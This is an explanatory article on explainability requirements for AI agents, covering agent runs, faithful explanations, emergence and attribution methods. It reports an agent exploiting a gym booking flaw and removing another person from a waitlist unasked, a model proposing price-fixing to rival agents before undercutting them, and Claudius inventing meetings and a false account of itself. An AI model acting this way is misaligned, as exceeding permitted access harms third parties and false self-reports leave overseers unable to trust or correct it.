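# Explainability requirements for autonomous AI agents: what can be explained, to whom, and who should be responsible

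## What an AI agent is and what explaining it means

Explainability requirements are the laws, professional rules and technical standards that oblige someone to account for what an automated system did. Explainable AI, the research field that supplies the methods, has mostly studied systems that make one prediction at a time, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over many steps by planning, calling tools and reacting to results. Today's agents are usually built around a language model. An agent may search a database, write to a customer and change a booking before any person looks at its work, and the people who rely on it often cannot tell why it took one step rather than another.

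### The agent loop

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe the language model as the reasoning core of an agent, not the whole of it. Around the model sit a perception part, which takes in a request or a tool's output, an action part, which calls outside software, and a memory, which carries information from one step to the next. The agent observes, reasons, acts, and then observes what its action brought about. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write one complete attempt at a task as a sequence:

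τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, …, sT)

Here, s is the agent's internal state at a given step, a is the action it takes (such as a tool call), o is the observation the action returns, and T marks the end. Research papers call this sequence a trajectory, or more plainly, a run. The execution record is the stored log of a run, including its inputs, tool calls, results, messages and saved state.

A conventional classifier computes y = f(x), so an explanation connects one input to one output. For an agent, Chaduvula and colleagues define success and failure over the whole run. An explanation therefore has to address why the agent chose a tool, dropped a strategy, carried a wrong state forward or failed to recover from an error.

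### A cancelled booking

Airline customer service is a well-studied setting for such questions. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves simulated customers under a written airline policy, using tools that read and change a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has much the same tools. It can look up a reservation, change its flights, cancel it, or transfer the customer to a human.

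In a hypothetical case, a passenger holds a standard economy ticket for Thursday and asks to fly on Friday instead. Under the airline's policy, staff can change a standard ticket directly but can only cancel and rebook a "basic economy" ticket. The starting state s0 contains the request and the policy.

| Step | Action | Observation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0: look up the reservation | o0: standard economy, Thursday | s1: "this ticket cannot be changed" (false) |
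| 1 | a1: search Friday flights | o1: one seat left | s2: plan to cancel Thursday, then book Friday |
| 2 | a2: offer the passenger the Friday flight | o2: the passenger accepts | s3: plan treated as approved |
| 3 | a3: cancel the reservation | o3: cancellation confirmed | s4: Friday seat still to book |
| 4 | a4: book the Friday seat | o4: error, flight full | s5: no booking at all |
| 5 | a5: transfer to a human | o5: transfer confirmed | s6: end of run |

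The lookup at step 0 returned correct data. The agent made the error in s1, when it applied the basic economy rule to a standard ticket, but the error did no harm until a3. Zhu and colleagues describe the same kind of delay, in which a mistake at step t can narrow the reasoning at t+2, affect the choice of tool at t+4 and become a visible failure only at t+7.

Nothing in the software stopped the cancellation. Yao and colleagues built some policy rules into their tools as automatic checks and left others for the agent to apply, as many real systems do. Their simulated customer also cannot see the messages between the agent and its tools. The passenger in the example agreed to fly on Friday and could not have known that a cancellation would come first.

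Agents are known to fail by misreading rules. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by GPT-4o in a retail version of the test and attributed a quarter of them to wrong decisions about the shop's rules. The same model solved about 35% of the airline tasks. By October 2025, the best score on these tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 54%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but this type of error is still a useful test of what an explanation has to reveal.

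The word "state" can refer to the agent or to its surroundings. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) uses it for the database and the customer's situation, which the agent sees only in part. It sorts failures into wrong tool arguments, policy violations and invented customer messages. The airline case would count as a policy violation. That label describes the moment when the database changed but leaves out the false entry in the agent's own state three steps earlier.

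### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability is the degree to which a particular person can get a usable account of why a system behaved as it did. For the passenger, that means an account of the cancellation that they can act on. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, which here would mean tracing the computations that led the model to the wrong rule. Transparency is the wider duty to disclose information about a system, which includes explaining its decisions and telling customers from the outset that a machine is answering them.

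Papers differ on whether interpretability and explainability mean the same thing. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, treats them as the same. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes them. It considers a simple linear regression interpretable because a reasonably skilled person can follow it unaided, but not explainable until something translates its weights for a layperson.

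Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, offer a formula:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

L is a learning algorithm that fits records R, described by features F, to target labels T (not the T that ends a run). I is an interpretation, a representation of the algorithm's logic, and E is the understanding that a user draws from it. Two users may reach a different E from the same I, so explainability depends on both the system and the user. The formula originated with classifiers and has no term for a sequence of actions.

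The term "transparency" causes the most confusion between disciplines. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, while European law treats it as a means to other ends, above all accountability. An airline could use a perfectly readable algorithm and still not be transparent in the legal sense if it told nobody it was using one.

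A justification is an argument that a decision was good, and it need not describe how the system reached that decision. A passenger told that "cancelling and rebooking is the approved route for tickets that cannot be changed" has been given a sound justification of a policy but has learned nothing about what went wrong.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reports the factors that produced the behaviour. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against confusing the two. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than any alternative, because legal consequences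 follow from a false account of the model's reasoning.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model worked just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is accurate either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model worked.

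Suppose the airline's agent writes, "The Friday flight filled up, so you have no booking." This is true, and the passenger may well accept it, but it is not a faithful explanation of the cancellation. "Your fare could not be changed, so I cancelled it" is more faithful because it gives the conclusion that led the agent to cancel, even though that conclusion was false. Faithfulness depends on how accurately an explanation describes the decision process, not on whether the decision was good, and a faithful explanation of a mistake lets someone find it.

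Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. That seems the only workable standard for agents too, but it leaves open who decides how faithful is enough.

### Three sources of opacity

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives three reasons why an explanation may not reach the person who wants it. An organisation may keep secret that it uses an AI system or how the system works, the person may lack the expertise to understand the explanation, or the system may be too complex for even trained specialists to understand.

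All three can occur in one incident. The airline does not show passengers the tool calls. A passenger who obtained the execution record might not understand much of it. An engineer with the full record could find the false entry in s1 within minutes and still not know why the model applied the wrong rule to that ticket. This is harder to work out when a system has emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody designed or predicted. Disclosure addresses secrecy but does little about the other two problems. Plain language or an expert intermediary can make up for missing expertise, while dealing with complexity requires better methods or simpler systems.

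Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person cannot grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On this account, something is a cause if changing it, with other causes held fixed, goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. In the airline case, an investigator could test whether the misread rule was a cause by replacing the false entry in s1 with the correct rule, leaving everything else unchanged and running the agent again several times. If the agent now mostly changes the ticket instead of cancelling it, the misread rule explains the cancellation, regardless of the model's internal structure.

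Vaassen reports an objection to transparency demands from Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that human decision-makers are opaque too. A hiring committee can tell a candidate that the references were weak without describing its members' neurons. On this view, we shouldn't ask more of a machine. The objection works against demands for total disclosure, but not against demands for causes described at a level people can use. Machines have a particular weakness in meeting this second demand, because they can produce the sentence "the references were weak" whether or not the references affected the decision.

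### What people ask when they ask why

According to Miller, people ask why one event happened rather than another they expected. The event that happened is called the fact, and the expected event, which people usually leave unstated, is called the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, the foil may be that she left it shut, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door. An answer may explain the fact relative to one foil but not another. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

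"Why did you cancel my booking?" can mean several such questions. If the passenger means "rather than change it", the answer is the misread rule. If the passenger means "rather than ask me first", the answer is that the agent's state recorded a yes to the Friday flight as a yes to the whole plan. If the passenger means "rather than secure the new seat first", the answer lies in the order of steps in s2. For agents in general, Chaduvula and colleagues ask why the agent took this action now, relative to the alternatives available in its current state. Answering that requires a record of the tools the agent could have called as well as those it did call.

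A clear foil makes the explainer's job easier. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton, who holds that a contrastive explanation names a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Cancelling the ticket and changing it would both have begun with the same request, lookup and policy document. Only the rule applied differs, so the explainer needs to mention only that rule.

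People rarely want all the causes of an event, and they favour causes that are abnormal, deliberate or recent. Faulty seals explain the loss of the Challenger space shuttle better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, although the explosion needed both. Favouring recent causes can mislead people about agents, whose errors can occur many steps before the damage. A passenger or a hurried supervisor might well settle on the sale of the last Friday seat as the cause, because it was recent and unlucky, and never trace the problem back to s1.

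Miller also argues that displaying a causal chain is not the same as explaining, because most lay readers cannot derive an answer from it. Sending the passenger the execution record might therefore explain nothing, even though it would disclose a great deal.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, disagree that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some call for an unbroken causal account instead, which someone reconstructing an accident may want. Miller's evidence also comes largely from people explaining everyday events to one another. Applying it to machines assumes, reasonably, that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them.

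### Who is asking

Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish regular users, expert users and outside bodies such as regulators. Gyevnar and colleagues adopt a division into developers, users, deployers and affected parties, and the engineering standard IEEE 7001 also sets levels of transparency by audience. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, here the airline. An affected person is someone the system's decision is about or applies to. The passenger is both a user and an affected person. If a human assistant had written to the agent on the passenger's behalf, the assistant would be the user and the passenger the affected person, each with their own questions.

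| Who asks | For what purpose | An answer that would serve |
|---|---|---|
| User | To decide what to do next | The Thursday booking is gone, no Friday seat exists, and a named desk can help now |
| Affected person | To contest the outcome and obtain a remedy | The agent applied the basic economy rule to a standard ticket; here is how to claim |
| Deployer | To decide whether to keep the agent running | The number of other standard tickets that met the same fate, and since when |
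| Developer | To repair the fault | The policy text and ticket data behind s1, and whether a correction changes a3 |
| Professional overseer | To step in before harm occurs | A warning before a3 that the agent is about to cancel a changeable ticket |
| Investigator | To establish what happened | The full run with times and software versions, including when the last seat sold |
| Court | To assign responsibility | Which checks the airline omitted, what it knew, and whether the loss followed from the error |

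The answers differ in timing and length as well as content. The overseer's answer is of no use after a3, and the investigator's cannot be given until the run ends. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect a legal or scientific expert to spend hours on an explanation and an ordinary user to want a short, directed one.

Purposes can also conflict. Vaassen argues that affected people need to know what they could change to get a different result, as a job applicant with weak references does. Such advice would mislead the airline passenger, because the request was in order and the fault lay elsewhere. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives users good reason to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets them place blame when the output is wrong. A court needs an accountable system, while an airline writing to an angry customer may prefer to restore trust. Miller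 notes that an explainer trying to restore trust can be tempted to give a more convincing account instead of a more accurate one.

Details that help one reader can be dangerous if another reader has them. Rosenfeld and Richardson give the example of security systems, where an explanation meant for the designer would help an attacker. Similarly, a developer could use a precise account of the wording that makes the airline's agent cancel tickets to fix the problem, but anyone else who read it could use the same wording to cause more cancellations.

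## Why emergent capabilities make agents hard to explain

Before anyone can explain the cancelled booking, somebody has to find out why the agent applied the wrong rule. In ordinary software, an engineer would look for the line of code or the design choice behind the behaviour. An agent's behaviour may have no such source, because some of what it does comes from emergent capabilities, which nobody designed or predicted. Its failures can be just as unforeseen. Researchers use "emergence" to mean several different things, and each makes agents hard to explain in a different way.

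### Scale, combination and crowds

The best-known use of "emergent" in this field comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and the smaller models' results could not have been used to predict it. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion.

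Agents rely on two abilities from the same list: following written instructions and reasoning in several steps. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only those roughly ten times that size. Those thresholds are now out of date, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them. Their more lasting observation is that developers had not explicitly trained the models on these tasks, and so probably do not know everything their models can do.

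Behaviour can also emerge when someone connects a model to memory and tools. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, reports on a man who asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software, reserved classes months earlier than normally allowed, and removed another person from a waitlist, which he had not asked it to do. A model on its own can only produce text, and a flaw in booking software has no effect until someone exploits it. Neither the model's test results nor an inspection of the gym's website would have shown that the agent might remove someone from a waitlist.

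Failures can also come from the combination. In the airline tasks that *Aegis* (2025) examined, 75% of GPT-4.1's failures occurred because the agent misused information it had, rather than because it lacked the information it needed. The model could apply a rule correctly when it saw the rule alone, but did so less reliably when the rule appeared among other information. Some agents wrongly concluded that the rules forbade a valid action, and told a customer that an eligible ticket could not be upgraded. The error in s1 of the airline example is of this type, and an exam on fare rules alone would probably have missed it.

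Groups of agents can behave in ways that no single agent could. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, simulated a year in which several models ran competing vending machines, each trying to earn the most money. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol emailed its competitors to propose a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol at once cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price. Sol's undercutting is easy to understand afterwards, given its goal of out-earning the others, but a price agreement and its collapse need at least two parties, so an explanation of any one agent's behavior leaves out part of the cause.

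Complexity scientists define emergence more strictly, and in their sense it makes a system easier to describe. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say a system shows emergence when a new and shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic detail. For example, engineers can describe a fluid by its mass and pressure and ignore the individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues argue that most of what language-model researchers call emergence is better described as learning or compression.

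Emergence in this strict sense would make agents easier to explain, because somebody could give the passenger only the short description. Agents are hard to explain because they produce new behaviour, and nobody yet has a short description that reliably predicts what they will do next.

### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a model has N parameters, and its average error per token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as N grows:

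loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss(N)), which also rises smoothly. Many tests, however, give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, then:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures of the same models.

| Probability that each token is right (p) | Exact-match accuracy (p^10) | Expected number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) |
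|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the second row to the third, p rises by 0.09 while accuracy rises by more than 0.5. A graph of accuracy would show what looks like a sudden new ability, even though the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.50, accuracy is about 0.001, so a model that gets half its tokens right would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

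Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to reach the correct answer, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand. They also scored image networks with a strict enough cut-off to create a jump where nobody had reported one.

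The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, although the curves it produces look much like the published ones. They also say that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in a 2022 paper. They found that loss improved in small models whose accuracy stayed near random, and warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. They also cautioned that this did not explain why accuracy rose sharply at a particular scale, or let anyone predict that scale.

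### What later work has added

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that their way of counting emergent abilities can miss apparent jumps. For part of their analysis, they divided the range of results by the median step between one model and the next, and looked for very high scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, far below the threshold of 100, even though most people would call the last step a jump. The example weakens that count, but it does not affect the hand-labelled cases or the arithmetic of p^L.

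Another reply is to compare models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by their size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues did this and found that certain abilities appeared only once loss fell below a threshold. The threshold remained when they used continuous metrics. The same paper describes a rival account, in which the supposedly new abilities are mostly in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

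The most informative experiments have trained the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) varied only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. On an addition task, models of the same size split into two clusters, depending on whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. The paper found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, after resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25%, the result expected from guessing, or better. A version three times larger consistently reached at least 25%.

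The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of loss, which is evidence that the scoring method alone did not produce them. The probability of acquiring the ability rose smoothly with model size, although each model either had it or lacked it. This also weakens the idea that an ability appears at a fixed size.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when a capability emerges. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that it had already seen once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models at the two largest sizes learned it abruptly, but at different points in training.

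The jump coincided with changes in several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words feed into a prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the missing performance. Researchers could therefore find a mechanism for the ability after it appeared, even though nobody could have predicted when it would appear. But the tasks required only one correct token, and the models were tiny by current standards.

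In October 2026, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of emergence as contested. The evidence is consistent with the view that scoring methods created many of the early reported jumps, but that some abilities do appear abruptly in a given model. For explanation, the findings about random seeds matter more than whether abilities emerge suddenly, because if two models built to the same specification can differ in what they are able to do, the specification cannot explain the difference.

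### If the objection is right

If Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every reported jump, developers could forecast a new model's abilities far better, given a suitable metric and enough test questions, and would have less excuse for being surprised. But most of the explanation problem would remain.

This argument concerns what happens as models grow, not behaviour that arises from connecting a model to a booking system or putting several agents in the same market. Smooth improvement per token can still mean abrupt change for the people who depend on an agent, because many of the outcomes they care about, such as whether a passenger has a seat, are all-or-nothing. If an agent must get 20 steps right and each step succeeds with probability 0.95, it completes about 36% of its runs. At 0.99 it completes about 82%. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents sometimes recover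 from mistakes, but a gradual improvement in an airline's model could still cause a large change in what its agent gets done.

A forecast also doesn't explain what happened to the passenger. The airline might correctly predict that its agent would mishandle two tickets in every thousand without knowing why it mishandled this one.

### From a missing reason to an untestable number of runs

Explanations of engineered things usually begin with a design decision. For example, a lift stops between floors because an engineer programmed it to stop when the door sensor fails. But no one at the airline or the model's developer decided that the agent should treat standard tickets as basic economy. The decision to leave the cancellation tool without an automatic fare check explains why nothing stopped the cancellation, but not why the agent attempted it.

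An investigator with no design decision to cite might turn to the developer's pre-release documentation, but it can describe only behaviour that somebody thought to test. The developer of a general-purpose model has probably never seen this airline's fare policy, and the airline can rewrite the policy or add a tool long after the model's release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act also tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards.

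The investigator then has only the run itself to examine, and the visible failure is often far from the original error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded links between where an error entered and where it became visible. In 43 of the runs, the error passed through three or more parts of the system. Commonly, an agent with a false belief in its working state sent that belief to another agent, and software then acted on it.

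In one collection of failed runs, fabricated facts surfaced a median of five steps after the error, faulty decisions after six, and misread observations after eight and a half, though the last figure rests on only ten cases. The delay in the airline example was shorter, with the cancellation coming three steps after the error. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so looking for a single cause would have been a mistake.

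Automated investigators have the same difficulty. *FALAT* (2026) notes that language models asked to find the faulty step often choose a later one that only carried the error forward. It proposes looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have produced the expected outcome. In the airline case, correcting the fare rule in s1 could have done so, but repeating the failed booking at a4 could not, because the flight was already full.

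Investigation is necessary because there are too many possible runs to test them all beforehand. An agent with three options at each of 20 steps has 3^20 possible paths, or about 3.5 billion. At one test per second, trying each path once would take about 110 years. If the passenger can also reply in either of two ways at five points in the conversation, the number of paths grows 32-fold, to more than 110 billion.

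A random sample of 10,000 realistic runs would give a good estimate of an agent's overall failure rate without testing every path, and many paths are absurd or equivalent anyway. The sample would be less reliable for rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in it. If the sample missed that failure, an airline that handled a million conversations would still see it about 100 times, and nobody would have studied it beforehand.

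### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a month in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, message customers and email staff at Andon Labs, who restocked the fridge.

Claudius did parts of the job well, but the shop lost money. Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, and refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it sold tungsten cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within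 days.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too ready to grant requests. This is the kind of short, high-level description that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind, and it fits the discounts well but other events badly. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, an agent too eager to please should have ordered the drink, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

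There is no similar account of what happened overnight on 31 March 2025. Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent woman named Sarah at Andon Labs. It wrote that it had visited the Simpsons' fictional address to sign a contract, and the next morning it offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, Claudius recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to normal.

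Anthropic had trained the model and could read the agent's messages and notes, but reported that it did not understand what had triggered the episode. The only complete explanation, which came from Claudius, was false.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models and better tools largely ended the weekly losses. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of the new agent. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, which may be why the second agent shared so many of the first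 one's weaknesses.

Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the manager did. But success in one office did not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over the shop, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Project Vend was a demonstration with no control group, and many of its customers were trying to trick the agent. Later ventures have used newer models, with mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes early success at a café in Stockholm, while Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. The two businesses differ in too many ways, including location, for anyone to attribute their results to the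 agent alone. Project Vend is useful for studying explainability because its detailed record shows that Anthropic could partly explain one of the agent's failures but could not explain another from the same month.

### Opacity without emergence

One could object that emergence adds nothing to the problem, because even a small neural network with fixed weights that does one narrow job is already opaque. In the Hyperdimensional essay *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball asks whether people will ever understand neural networks, and he has pointed out in a comment that the essay concerns networks far smaller and less capable than GPT-4o. Krakauer and colleagues likewise cite Anthropic research that found enormous complexity behind a model's responses even in simple contexts.

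The view is right about inner workings, because nobody can read the reason for a decision from the weights of either a small credit-scoring network or a large language model. The two problems can also occur separately, since Baherwani and colleagues found a mechanism behind an ability that had emerged abruptly.

But for many purposes, people who rely on a small fixed model can explain it well enough without understanding the network's internals. They know what it is for, because someone chose the labels it learned from. They can test it across the range of inputs it will receive. They can enter the same application twice and get the same score, or change the applicant's income and see whether the score changes.

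Emergent behaviour makes the older problem of opacity worse by weakening the usual ways around it. An agent's purpose is too broad to account for a particular action, and tests cover only a fraction of its possible runs. Repeating a run may produce a different one. Changing a single input can alter every later step, so comparing behaviour with and without the change requires many repeated runs. Calling a behaviour emergent does not explain it, since the term only means that nobody predicted it.

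Ball expects careful engineering to make these systems fairly, perhaps very, predictable, whether or not anyone fully understands them. The airline could start by having its cancellation tool block the cancellation of any ticket that staff are allowed to change. That check would have saved the passenger's Thursday seat, even though the airline would still not know why its agent had applied the wrong rule.

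## Methods that score inputs, and why they fit agents poorly

Attribution methods, the best-known tools for explaining why an AI system produced a particular output, score how much each input or component contributed to that output. Researchers designed most of them, and the related method of counterfactual explanation, for systems that take a fixed list of inputs and produce a single output, such as a decision to refuse a loan.

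### One loan refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who scores 50 or more:

score = 20 + (income in thousands of euros) − 5 × (missed payments)

An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments scores 40, so the lender refuses the loan. A real lender's model might have dozens of inputs and no readable formula, but this small example makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

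Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to a model's internals. An analyst makes many altered copies of the application, gets the model's score for each one, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

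Here, f is the lender's model, π gives nearby copies more weight, L measures how badly g imitates f on those copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. g would roughly recover the lender's formula, with one point gained per €1,000 of income and five points lost per missed payment. If f were more complicated, g would hold only for similar applicants.

LIME can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. They also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model's behaviour changes sharply even among very similar cases. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that choosing the altered copies at random adds further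 uncertainty.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when the analyst knows only those inputs. The last bracket is the change in expected score when the analyst also learns i, and the weights average this change over every order in which the analyst could learn the inputs.

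Most models cannot score an application with blanks in it, so analysts fill the gaps using data from other applicants. If the average applicant earns €40,000 and has missed one payment, the scores are:

| What the analyst knows | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 |
| Income only | 45 |
| Missed payments only | 50 |
| Both | 40 |

With two inputs, each weight is 1/2:

φ(income) = ½(45 − 55) + ½(40 − 50) = −10

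φ(missed payments) = ½(50 − 55) + ½(40 − 45) = −5

The two values add up to the 15-point difference between this applicant and the average one. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

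Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, 2017). This applicant would have received the loan if they had €10,000 more income or no missed payments. SHAP gives income twice the weight of missed payments, yet either change would have been enough. The two results are consistent because SHAP compares the applicant with the average, while a counterfactual compares the applicant with the approval threshold.

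These methods describe the lender's model, which may be wrong about the world, so none of them shows that low income causes people to default. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) advises telling users when an explanation is not causal, so that they do not draw the wrong conclusions from it.

### Three components that all have to work

Now suppose the airline's agent has a planner that decides what to do, a retriever that fetches the fare policy, and an executor that calls the booking tools. It needs all three to succeed. The value v is therefore 1 for the full set and 0 for the other seven possible sets, including the empty one. Adding the planner makes a difference only when the retriever and executor are already there, so only one term of the formula is not zero:

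φ(planner) = (2! × 0! / 3!) × (1 − 0) = 1/3

The retriever and the executor also get 1/3 each. If the agent cancels a booking by mistake, the planner may have misread the rule, the retriever may have fetched the wrong policy, or the executor may have called the wrong tool. The scores are the same in all three cases because they describe how the agent is built, not what happened in the run. Using the result of the failed run instead does not help, because the full set would then also score 0, which gives every component a score of 0.

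Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP cannot meaningfully assign credit inside an agent. In their account, SHAP assumes that inputs can replace one another and that every combination of inputs has a meaningful value. But each of an agent's components depends on the ones before it, so most combinations are either undefined or certain to fail. The components' contributions also multiply instead of adding up.

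Their conclusion about diagnosis is right, but the premise that the Shapley formula requires interchangeable components is too strong. The formula works with any rule that gives each combination of components a number, including one that gives 0 to every incomplete agent. When no component can replace another and success is all-or-nothing, the values are still defined, but they are all equal and so cannot show which component failed.

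An investigator can do better by asking what would happen if a component were corrected instead of removed. If only the planner erred, correcting it makes the run succeed and correcting the others has no effect, so the planner scores 1 and the others 0. If the planner and the retriever both erred, each scores 1/2. These scores identify the fault, but to calculate them the investigator has to know what a correct plan looks like and rerun the agent with different combinations of corrections. By then, the investigator has already found the error from the reruns, and the formula only helps to divide the blame.

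Another option is to explain each component with the method that suits it best, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the results would have no common scale. An investigator might have a heat map of an image, a set of weights on words and a log of tool calls, and still be unable to tell whether the agent misread its input or chose the wrong tool.

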